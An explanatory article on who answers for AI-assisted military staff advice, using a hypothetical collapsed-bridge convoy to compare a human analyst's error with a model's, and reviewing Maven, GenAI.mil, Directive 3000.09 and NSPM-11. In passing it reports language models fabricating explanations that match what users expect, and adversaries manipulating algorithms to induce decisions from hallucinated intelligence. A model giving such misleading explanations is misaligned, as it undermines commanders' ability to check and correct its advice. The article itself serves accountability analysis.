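# Accountability for AI-Assisted Military Advice: Who Answers for a Recommendation the Commander Has Signed

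## How does a staff recommendation become the commander's own?

Accountability for AI-assisted military advice concerns who must answer when a commander approves a recommendation that software helped produce and it proves wrong. Armed forces have long separated advising from deciding. A staff of officers gathers information, works out plans and recommends what to do. The commander accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation, then answers to the next commander up for the result. Militaries now give parts of that staff work to AI systems, from ranking targets to planning ammunition deliveries, but the custom of holding commanders answerable for advice they approve developed when the advisers were human.

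### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

Discussions of accountability tend to conflate four terms. *Authority* is the right to decide and give orders, and a commander can delegate it. *Responsibility* means that a decision and its results properly belong to a particular person. *Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *Liability* is exposure to a legal penalty or to a duty to pay compensation.

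Suppose a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, needs fuel. Its logistics officer, a major, recommends sending the tankers by a northern road because it saves two hours. The brigade commander, a colonel, approves. A bridge on the road gives way under the first tanker, injuring the driver and flattening a farmer's pump house. Only the colonel had the authority to order the movement. The colonel is responsible for choosing the road, and the major for assessing it. The colonel is accountable to the general who commands the division, who can demand an explanation and can remove the colonel from command even if no court would convict anybody over the decision. Liability is a separate question, because a court could punish the colonel only for breaking a legal rule, and the farmer would probably have to claim against the state.

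### From guidance to order

The U.S. Army calls its planning procedure the military decision-making process. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a 1997 manual that later editions replaced, describes a sequence that runs from receipt of the mission through mission analysis to the development, analysis, comparison and approval of courses of action, and ends with the production of orders. A course of action is one complete way of carrying out the mission. The process now appears in the field manual FM 5-0. The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* announced the release of FM 5-0 together with FM 6-0, a new manual on staff organization.

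The commander's first contribution is guidance. ADP 6-0, the U.S. Army's July 2019 doctrine publication on command, centers that guidance on the "commander's intent", a brief statement of why the unit is carrying out the operation and what the situation should look like when it ends. The staff builds its courses of action from the intent, which commanders are supposed to write themselves. ADP 6-0 includes a recollection by Field Marshal William Slim, the British commander in Burma in the Second World War. Slim wrote none of the dozens of operation orders issued in his name, because he always had someone who could do it better, but he did draft the paragraph that stated his intention. An order can therefore be the commander's own even if other people wrote everything in it except the intent.

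In the next step, analysis, each staff officer gathers the information that matters in their own field, such as intelligence or supply, and works out how it affects each course of action, according to a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects experience from Army operations and exercises. The handbook also warns that errors made early in the process cause more trouble as planning continues. In the fuel example, the major might take the bridge's load rating from a two-year-old survey. That figure then affects every course of action that uses the northern road, but the options presented to the colonel show a travel time based on the rating instead of the rating itself.

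The staff then compares the options against criteria such as speed, risk and fuel consumed. Advisers have a lot of quiet influence at this step because the choice of criteria and weights largely determines which option wins. If they give speed enough weight, the northern road wins. TC 1-05, a U.S. Army training circular, tells staff officers not to bias the evaluation criteria in favor of any course of action.

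At the decision briefing, the staff presents the options and recommends one. TC 1-05 estimates that a five-minute answer for the commander may take ten hours of staff work. Staffs exist to condense work in this way, but as a result the commander approves a great deal of work that he or she has never seen. The remedy is to ask questions. The colonel can ask where the bridge rating came from and when anyone last looked at the bridge. But even all-human staffs fall short of this model in practice. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) draws on observations from several large headquarters exercises, in which staffs often failed to supply the information the commander needed to decide.

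The commander then decides, which ADP 6-0 defines as selecting the course of action most favorable to the mission. Deciding also includes knowing whether and when to decide, and understanding the consequences. A writer for NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the U.S. National Defense University, set a more demanding standard, arguing that because nobody but the commander should be responsible for the decision, the commander must be deeply involved in every step of the estimate that leads to it. Few commanders of large formations could meet that standard for every decision. But the commander takes part because the decision will be the commander's, and that responsibility doesn't depend on taking part, so a commander who skipped the steps would still own the result.

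The order comes last, and the staff usually drafts it. The standard written order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Because an order can also be spoken or signaled, "signature" is shorthand for any recorded approval, including spoken approval over the radio that a duty officer logs.

The major's recommendation binds nobody until the colonel approves it. Approval turns it into an order that subordinates are legally required to obey. ADP 6-0 treats this legal power to enforce orders as one of the things that set commanders apart from managers. Approval also makes the northern road the colonel's decision, even though the major proposed it. The general will call the colonel about it and has no need to find out whose idea it was.

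Some staff officers make decisions themselves. The U.S. Army's *Staff Positions* (2014), a chapter from the older staff manual, limits a coordinating staff officer's authority to advising, planning and coordinating within a field of interest, but it allows the commander to add authority over specific matters. A director of logistics operations, for instance, may run support activities as well as advise on them. An officer given this added authority uses it on the commander's behalf, and the commander still answers for the officer's decisions, such as approving routine convoys.

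### The norm of command accountability

Command accountability is the military norm that commanders answer to their superiors for their unit's conduct. Its main American text, the U.S. Army's Army Regulation (AR) 600-20, *Army Command Policy* (2025), states that "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do." Under the same paragraph, commanders divide responsibility and authority among subordinate commanders and staff members and may hold them responsible for what they do, but retain overall responsibility. ADP 6-0 likewise states that delegating authority does not absolve commanders of their responsibility to the next commander up. It also assigns command to an individual person, not an organization or a headquarters. AR 600-20 further limits command to commissioned and warrant officers, with the President as the only civilian exception.

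Canada's regulations similarly make a commanding officer responsible for the unit's entire organization and safety, and largely let that officer decide how to divide detailed work among subordinates.

The American texts are not fully consistent. An older edition of FM 6-0 contains the classic formula that commanders may delegate authority but never responsibility, whereas AR 600-20 has commanders delegate portions of both. ADP 6-0 makes subordinates accountable for their use of delegated authority and, in the same sentence, makes commanders "solely responsible and accountable" for what those subordinates do with it. Read literally, that is a contradiction, but it disappears once one asks to whom each person answers. The major answers to the colonel for the assessment of the road, and the colonel answers to the general for the convoy, including the major's assessment. Delegating to the major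 does not reduce the colonel's accountability to the general, and the word "solely" makes sense only from the general's point of view.

One reason for so strict a norm is that it gives every superior exactly one person to ask, and that person cannot answer that the staff got it wrong. Another is that people check work more carefully when they cannot blame a subordinate for the errors. This makes it sensible for ADP 6-0 to move directly from the commander's sole accountability to a duty to check on subordinates.

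I think the norm is fair only because answering for something is broader than taking the blame for it. Otherwise, it would be unfair to make a colonel answer for a crack in a bridge that no reasonable inquiry would have found.

The general can hear the colonel's explanation and find the decision sound. ADP 6-0 distinguishes accepting risk from gambling, which it defines as risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome. By that standard, a colonel who asked about the bridge and got a credible answer took a risk, but one who never asked may have gambled. Any consequences are professional, such as a bad evaluation or removal from command. Criminal punishment of superiors for their subordinates' crimes falls under a separate doctrine, superior responsibility, which has its own conditions.

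### What the staff officer still owes

Under military rules, an adviser remains accountable after the commander signs, even if the commander answers for everything. The major's duties to the colonel existed before the approval and continue after it.

A staff officer's first duties are accuracy and candor. TC 1-05 calls for staff officers to take an unbiased look at the problem and offer the best solution they can find, with full effort even when they expect the commander to disagree. Candor includes disclosing doubt. Under AR 600-20, soldiers must tell the commander about problems that affect discipline, morale or the mission, and a load rating that the major does not quite trust is such a problem. The duty continues after the commander decides, because circumstances can change. According to ADP 6-0, commanders use feedback from subordinates to correct their understanding and modify their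 plans, and a subordinate who finds that the plan no longer fits the situation should report this when able. If heavy rain undermines the bridge on the morning of the convoy, the major must speak up even though the colonel has already decided.

Military law can enforce part of this. The provisions of AR 600-20 that prescribe specific conduct are punitive, so a violation can lead to discipline or trial under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces. Articles 92 and 107 of the Code apply more directly to staff advice. Article 92 makes dereliction of duty an offense, whether through neglect or willful failure. Article 107 punishes false official statements, but only if the speaker knew the statement was false and meant to deceive.

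Under these rules, if the major checked the bridge survey with proper care and the surveyors had made a mistake, the major has committed no offense and is perhaps not at fault. If the major never looked at the survey's date, that is poor staff work, and in a serious case it could amount to dereliction. If the major knew that engineers had condemned the bridge and briefed it as sound to win the argument for the northern road, Article 107 becomes relevant. The colonel has to explain the convoy to the general in every case, but the explanation varies, as does what the colonel may then do about the major.

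An officer who faced punishment for every wrong estimate would hedge every estimate, and the colonel would learn less. This is a reason not to treat advisers more harshly, although one could argue that the major's greater knowledge of bridges justifies it. Setting the legal threshold at neglect or deceit leaves honest error to milder tools, such as the performance counseling that AR 600-20 requires, and keeps it safe for an adviser to be definite.

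### AI decision support systems

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to analyze information or generate recommendations for a human decision-maker. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found no single clean definition in the literature and settled on six functions. Such a system takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares a common body of knowledge, and connects directly to existing systems. For a logistics planner, the output might be a list of the units most likely to run short of ammunition, with options for resupplying them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sorts the outputs that underpin decisions on the use of force into descriptions of a situation, proposed courses of action, and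 predictions.

Some of these outputs are more trustworthy than others. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. Software can predict how long a tanker needs to cover forty kilometers much better than it can predict whether the enemy will attack the road.

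An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. It differs from decision support in where the human decision falls, but the technology need not differ. The same image-recognition model could nominate a vehicle to a targeting officer or steer a munition into it. With decision support, the output takes effect only if a person approves it. American policy makes the same distinction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not to software that analyzes intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander.

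The line between advice and decision is less clear in practice. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, describes systems that help commanders to observe, orient, decide and act, which covers the whole cycle and not just the advice. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include automation among their six functions, and it extends to drafting and transmitting execution orders once someone has decided. A single system might therefore supply the mission analysis, propose the courses of action, score them against one another and, once the commander has approved one, write the order. An interviewee in the *Q&A* from Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, says governance is difficult because these systems can enter military decision-making at many different steps and it is not always easy to track what part they played.

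## What changes when a model produces the recommendation?

The size of the change depends on how much of the advice the software supplied. A planner who uses AI to find an old bridge survey still has to read it, but one who submits a model-written paragraph may have read nothing else. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that critics of "military AI" lump together systems with quite different flaws, so an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. The same caution applies to advice, because AI may find and merge data, flag items in it, rank them, generate options or write the recommendation.

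### From merged data to finished advice

The Maven Smart System does all five to some extent. The data company Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Every regional command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reported more than 100,000 users. Maven began as an intelligence tool, but ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, named after the Pentagon's chief AI officer, lists logistics, supply chains and force readiness among its newer uses.

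Maven's most basic function is to merge data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a single map that replaces several disconnected terminals. The version at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When two sources give different figures for a bridge, the software's settings may determine which one appears on the map. Merging can also produce conclusions that no person wrote. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* recounts a software executive's hypothetical case in which an AI system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records works out which units will struggle over the next sixty days, although no single document contains that assessment. The executive was worried about secrecy, but the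 assessment also complicates accountability because it has no author to question.

Flagging directs human attention. Maven's image-recognition models draw a yellow box around possible targets in drone or satellite video, and analysts review the labels. They can catch a wrong box, but they are much less likely to catch a vehicle the software missed, because nobody has time to watch all the video. The same goes for text. During the 2026 war with Iran (Operation Epic Fury), specialists at U.S. Transportation Command built a tool to pick out and summarize diplomatic cables likely to affect the command's routes, according to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. The tool spared the command's political adviser hundreds of pages of reading, so the adviser presumably would not have seen a relevant cable that it missed.

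Ranking comes closer to a decision. For a given strike, Maven can propose and rank the available weapons, and users can compare them by time, distance and fuel. Somebody has to choose how much each factor counts. A staff does this when it weights its criteria, but with a model the choice may be made by a developer the commander has never met.

AI can also generate the options. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in Air Force experiments in 2025, two vendors' systems produced and ranked over 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour. No commander will read about 300 solutions per problem, so in practice the ranking determines which handful anyone considers. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, calls this a "triage trap".

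A staff officer has the least to do when a model writes the recommendation. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, passed two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). It offers ChatGPT, Grok and Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Headquarters use such tools for serious staff products. In November 2025, U.S. Space Command brought together more than 70 leaders to work on its 2026 campaign order with AI tools. Staff members verified the output, a process one organizer called "AI generated, human curated" (Oxford, 2026, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*). At U.S. Army Pacific, every commander's update opens with a "data minute" on uses of generative AI, according to Siegel.

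When a tired officer writes up a crossing plan, the vague sentences tend to be about things the officer didn't check, which helps a reader spot the gaps. A language model's prose can hide those gaps because it can be equally smooth whether the bridge rating is from yesterday or from before a flood.

### The river crossing

Suppose the brigade from the fuel example has to move ammunition across a river before dawn. An old steel bridge beside a mill saves three hours compared with the highway bridge downstream. Engineers once rated the mill bridge at 60 tons. After a spring flood they inspected it again and cut the rating to 30, but their report stayed in their own files and never reached the database the brigade's planners use. A loaded ammunition truck weighs 40 tons. The major recommends the mill bridge and the colonel approves. The bridge fails under the second truck, and four soldiers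 die.

In one version, a captain on the major's staff did the analysis. She looked up the rating, saw that the survey predated the flood, found nothing newer, and used the rating without calling the engineers. The major had worked with her for two years and trusted her. He asked about the approach road and passed the estimate on. When the colonel asked whether the bridge would hold, the major said it was rated for 60 tons.

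In the other version, the major asked an AI decision support system for the best crossing. The software merged road, weather and bridge records, ranked three crossings and wrote a paragraph recommending the mill bridge as "suitable for all brigade vehicles." The major checked the distances and timings, which were right, and submitted the paragraph. The colonel asked the same question and got the same answer.

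| | The captain's error | The model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Who knew about the new rating | The engineers | The engineers |
| Who knew the old rating predated the flood | The captain | Nobody in the brigade, although the date was in the database record |
| Who checked the rating | The captain compared it with the truck's weight but did not call the engineers | Nobody |
| What the major checked | The approach road | Distances and timings |
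| Who endorsed the rating | The captain and the major | The major |
| Who approved the crossing | The colonel | The colonel |

The engineers' lapse and the colonel's decision are the same in both versions. The paperwork may look identical too, but the model's version lacks the captain, who had seen the date, should have worried about it, and had vouched for the figure before the major did.

An investigator also loses a witness when a model produces the recommendation. The captain can explain why she didn't call the engineers. She may have assumed that they would have updated the database after any new inspection, or she may have suspected that the old figure was wrong and not bothered to call. Her answer does much to distinguish honest error from neglect. With the model, the investigator can establish which record the software retrieved, but no one can explain the decision to trust that record,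 because no one made it.

This does not make the model a worse analyst than the captain. If the engineers' report had been in the database, software might well have found it faster. It could also compare the date of every bridge survey with the date of the last flood, which few captains would do at three in the morning. The weak point was the supply of data, and Probasco and colleagues tell commanders to ask how often any such system's data is updated. Real staffs already depend on this kind of answer. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays an earlier report that Transportation Command used AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access early in the war. Assessing whether a runway can take a loaded transport aircraft is much like assessing whether a bridge can take a loaded truck.

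### What the captain had that the model lacks

The colonel's best check on advice is to ask about it. A language model will answer as many questions as the colonel has time for, but it is harder to know whether the answers are reliable. Probasco and colleagues warn that language models can fabricate justifications, which tend to match what the user expects rather than how the model produced the recommendation. They cite research showing that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. Newer models may give more faithful explanations, but the colonel couldn't tell that from the answer alone.

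Captains rationalize too, but an investigator can compare a captain's account with her notes and her colleagues' memories. War on the Rocks gives the example of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, where the review reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. Good logs would show what a model received, perhaps more exactly than any analyst could remember, but they may not show why those inputs led to that output. This problem mostly affects language models and similar systems. If a simple ranking algorithm with known weights put the mill bridge first, an engineer could rerun it and see exactly why.

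A good captain also volunteers doubts. She might mention, as she leaves the briefing, that she has seen nothing on that bridge since the flood. Developers can build in some of these doubts, for example by attaching a warning to every rating more than a year old, but it is harder to build in doubts that nobody thought of in advance. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 exercise in which Army strategists used Donovan, Scale AI's generative AI tool, to help draft policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. The officers never considered Taiwan, the tool didn't mention it, and the omission was noticed only when the human facilitator pointed it out at the end.

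Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot, by its design, reason about situations without precedent. One exercise with one tool can't support that claim, and they call their own evidence anecdotal. The human strategists missed Taiwan as well. The exercise does illustrate a more modest point, that a tool working from a staff's own question and documents may well repeat their omissions, such as the flood in the river crossing.

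Refusal also works differently for a model. An officer can object to an order when it arrives, based on the facts at the time, and must refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, but they set those limits beforehand, and the customer may try to negotiate them away. Anthropic, whose Claude models powered Maven's language tools, refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026 and that Anthropic has sought a rehearing. The company refused on the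 model's behalf, and its terms covered whole classes of use, so they do not address a single bad recommendation about a bridge.

The clearest difference is in sanctions. The captain has a reason to check the survey's date because she expects to answer for any mistake, but a model has no career to lose. The Army can retrain or withdraw a faulty model to protect the next convoy, but the prospect of withdrawal doesn't improve today's recommendation. Withdrawal may also be slow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that other models were not easy to switch on in classified systems.

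The model might have a better track record than the captain, since testers could run it on thousands of past crossings, more than any officer will plan in a career. But a test record applies only to one version of a model in one kind of setting. Probasco and colleagues point out that a model trained to recognize flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily perform well in Germany. If another company's model replaces Claude inside Maven, users may see the same screen even though a different model is producing the advice. Some tools also go into use with almost no record. Transportation Command's specialists built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the Iran war and aimed for a first working version of each within 24 hours. About half remain in use, according to the command's chief data officer.

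### When three sections agree

Before a risky move, a commander may want several staff sections to agree. Suppose the colonel asks intelligence, operations and logistics about the mill bridge, and all three say it will hold. If each section would miss the new rating one time in ten, and they work independently, all three will miss it about one time in a thousand. If all three ask the same model, which draws on the same database, they will all miss it about one time in ten, so their agreement gives the colonel no more evidence than one section's answer would.

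Human staffs have always had this problem, since three officers can read the same outdated survey. A language model makes it harder to notice because it will phrase its answer differently for each section. The intelligence officer's version discusses enemy patrols and the logistics officer's discusses axle loads, but both rest on the same 60-ton figure. The model's inputs may also be shared. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A headquarters that reads those reports and then asks Maven for a second opinion could be using the same data twice.

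An enemy could exploit this. General Randall Reed, who heads Transportation Command, warned that adversaries may manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence," according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). A forged bridge report in a common database could mislead every section, rather than only the one whose captain it fooled.

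Using more than one model helps with part of the problem. At Space Command's summit, the teams used one AI tool on the first day and a different one on the second, and could compare the results, which might expose one tool's peculiarities. But the teams had also compiled doctrine, manuals and other reference documents for the tools, and two tools given the same wrong document can both repeat its errors. In the mill bridge case, the colonel would have learned more by calling the engineers than by using a second model.

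### The two endorsements

A recommendation that reaches the colonel through a staff officer carries two endorsements, the officer's when he submits it and the colonel's when he approves it. By submitting the crossing plan, the major presents it as advice he has examined and is prepared to defend. He vouches for the facts it depends on, for the reasoning that led from them to the mill bridge, and for having disclosed any doubts. By approving it, the colonel judges that saving three hours is worth the risk as described, and that the description is good enough to act on. The colonel doesn't certify the load rating, because nobody expects a brigade commander to inspect bridge records, and this is why the major's endorsement matters so much.

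Wilcox and Metcalf argue that good staff officers "own" a problem as if its outcome affected them personally. They say officers should use AI to increase their own understanding, because a person will brief the plan and answer for it. If a tool begins to erode that understanding, they advise officers to stop and work without it. This is their argument, not a regulation, but it follows from the duties of accuracy and candor that staff officers already have, which apply to the advice no matter who or what drafted it.

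The paper also describes a case in which ownership failed. In a wargame at the Army War College in July 2025, a team asked Donovan, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan early in the game. Half an hour into play, the team realized that the plan ignored limits on resources, yet one member still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." The paper attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. The player also wasn't endorsing the plan, since he or she could no longer defend it on its merits and cited only its source.

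The major doesn't have to redo the model's analysis to own it, just as he never redid the captain's. If he had to, AI would save the staff no work. War on the Rocks makes a similar point about targeting, where questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. The major could own the captain's estimate because he understood what it depended on and had good reason to trust her with the rest. With the model, he needs the same understanding and some substitute for that trust, such as test results on similar problems or a check of his own. The crossing plan has dozens of inputs, but only a few could get someone killed if they were wrong. The major isn't ready to submit the plan until he can say which those are. The load rating is one of them, and he can check it with a phone call.

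Signing the same form commits the major to more when a model did the analysis. When the captain did it, he relied on a trained officer who had her own duty to get the rating right. With the model, nobody else in the brigade has that duty unless the brigade has assigned someone to keep the bridge data current. This doesn't make the major guilty of anything. If the brigade had tested the system on bridge records and told its staff to rely on it, his reliance might have been reasonable, and the general would want to know who ran the tests.

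### Disclosed, undisclosed and direct

Suppose the major tells the colonel that a model chose the crossing, and that he checked the timings but not the bridge's load rating. The colonel can then send someone to call the engineers, or decide there is no time and go ahead without the check. Going ahead would be the colonel's own decision, made with knowledge of the gap. The major remains answerable for what he did vouch for, and for whether he should have called the engineers himself before the briefing. Merely labelling the plan "AI-assisted" achieves almost none of this. On a staff that uses these tools daily, the label would soon appear on everything, and the colonel would learn nothing about the bridge from it. The major could even use it as a disclaimer, to submit advice without quite standing behind it.

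Suppose the major says nothing about the model. His silence isn't automatically dishonest, since nobody announces that they used a spreadsheet, but it matters if it misled the colonel about who had checked what. A colonel who believes that the captain prepared the estimate will assume that a person looked at the bridge record, and will use the available questions on something else. The major is no less answerable for the rating than if he had disclosed the model, and he has also deprived the colonel of a reason to ask about it. If the colonel asks who checked the bridge and the major names the captain, knowing that she never saw the plan, he has made a false statement. Pentagon officials have been open about generative tools, at least in public. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, reports that they have boasted of using GenAI.mil to generate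 reports to Congress.

In the third case, the output goes straight to the commander. At Transportation Command during the Iran war, General Reed could ask a bot each morning what had happened in the past 24 hours and get a summary in about 15 seconds, including how many movements were late. Vincent reports that compiling this summary used to take four or five people several hours. Decisions depend on the summary even though it isn't a recommendation, and the people who once compiled it would have had a chance to notice a figure that looked wrong.

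If the colonel had asked the system for a crossing at three in the morning and ordered the convoy over the mill bridge, nobody would have endorsed the plan by submitting it. The major would have nothing to answer for unless he had helped set up the tool. The colonel would have been both adviser and commander, with the adviser's duty to find out what the recommendation depended on, but probably without the time or training to do it.

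Further down the chain, some systems also take people out of the routine handling of information. In Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026), the head of Air Force Special Operations Command describes bots that convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification and deliver it to cockpits within two or three seconds, a task that takes human operators 20 to 30 minutes. He says the humans are "on the loop," supervising instead of handling each item, and credits the tool with saving many aircraft. At that speed, nobody can endorse each warning before a pilot acts on it. A person can still endorse the tool by testing it, deciding what it may send and watching for errors, and that person would have to explain a bad warning.

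## Whom do military rules hold accountable for AI-assisted advice?

AR 600-20 already makes the colonel accountable for the mill bridge, because commanders answer for everything their command does, including a convoy that the staff planned with software. AI-specific rules could also hold someone else accountable, such as the major who submitted the plan or the person who should have put the engineers' report in the database, and could require a record of who checked what. The American rules with the most detailed duties apply to weapons, while those broad enough to cover staff advice are much less specific about who must do what.

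### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is best known for requiring that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." That duty falls on the people who build and buy weapons. It doesn't specify how much judgment a commander must use in a given case, and the directive never defines "appropriate."

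The Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy does not require a person to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who believed that a human had to authorize every engagement. CSIS calls him "simply wrong." The 2023 version supports CSIS because it sets up a review process for autonomous weapons, which would be pointless if the policy banned them by requiring human approval for every strike.

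The directive requires anyone who authorizes, directs or carries out the use of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. This duty covers the commander who approves an attack and the operator who launches it, but not a staff officer who only recommends it. The civilian heads of the military services must certify that operators have been trained and ensure that commanders understand the limits of a system's autonomy. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, unless it falls into one of a few exempt categories or the Deputy Secretary waives the review for urgent military need.

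This process produces records of legal reviews, test results and senior approvals. The directive contains no penalty of its own, so anyone who ignored it would face ordinary military discipline.

None of this covers the river crossing, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that alert operators to possible targets or prioritize selected targets. Headquarters software can also do both. The same ranking model could therefore fall under the directive as part of a weapon system but not as a planning tool on a staff officer's screen.

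For weapons, the directive calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can see, audit and explain, and for further testing when the software changes after its initial trials. If similar duties applied to the crossing tool, its developers might have had to show the brigade where the bridge ratings came from and how old they were. The Pentagon would also have had to retest the tool when a supplier replaced the model inside it.

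### The AI principles and whether they still apply

The Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020, do apply to the crossing plan, because they cover all AI capabilities. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the first principle, Pentagon personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI.

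That makes the colonel, the major and the database manager all responsible, without specifying what each answers for. The principle of traceability applies more directly to the problem at the bridge. It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of how the technology works, including through data sources they can audit. The major, who didn't know that the load rating predated the flood, arguably lacked that understanding. But the principle leaves open whether he should have acquired it himself or the Army should have given it to him.

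The principles still apply, at least on paper. Directive 3000.09 reproduces them, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, describes the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" program as the way to implement them. The Pentagon's leadership has been less committed to such checks. In a January speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment," according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

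A 2021 memo developed the principles into six tenets, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction." Her team surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects. Four said the requirements for their projects weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, given that the Pentagon reports 378 uses of AI, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, requirements are the natural place to turn a principle into something a developer must deliver, and doing this costs least at an early stage.

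A principle that makes all personnel responsible has to be turned into duties for particular posts, and the office that could help with this is short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's implementation plan were still incomplete. The council that brings the services together on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it had no charter setting its duties or meeting schedule. During that gap, Representative Don Bacon told a hearing on the Pentagon's AI work that the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what." He was talking about senior officials, but a principle that covers all personnel leaves the same uncertainty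 at lower levels.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. One of its four "pillars" is accountability, under which commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met."

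The two sentences before that one set out these obligations. They forbid the use of AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and they require respect for civil liberties and privacy. A commander would breach them by using AI to spy illegally on Americans but not by sending a 40-ton truck over a 30-ton bridge, so the memorandum's accountability clause has little to do with operational advice.

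The clause covers only certain wrongs, but summaries of the memorandum make it sound broader. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* promises "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command." The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as placing accountability for AI use in the military chain of command instead of with external regulators, which is a fair account of who would do the judging. The privacy group EPIC doubts that the clause does much even about the wrongs it covers, objecting in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little information on how to protect the rights it mentions.

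Another pillar, assurance, does cover advice. It requires the agencies to test the AI they adopt and ensure that it is reliable and controllable. The duty falls on the "national security enterprise" as a whole, so no particular officer would have to explain an untested crossing tool. The memorandum also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or its officers, so the families of the four soldiers could not sue under it. Its only express penalty, the termination of contracts, applies to suppliers.

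The memorandum did order other officials to write new rules. One is a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, which could cover planning tools as well as weapons. Another is an update to Directive 3000.09, due within 90 days (by September 3, 2026). The update is meant to ensure that the military adopts "AI systems that respect the chain of command." That phrase is broad enough to include decision support, although the directive itself is about weapons.

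In July, Tan (2026) described the update as pending in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the revision without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine. Either way, the 2023 directive is still the version that a commander, a court or a journalist can consult.

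### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and The Straits Times carries Bloomberg's report under the headline *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

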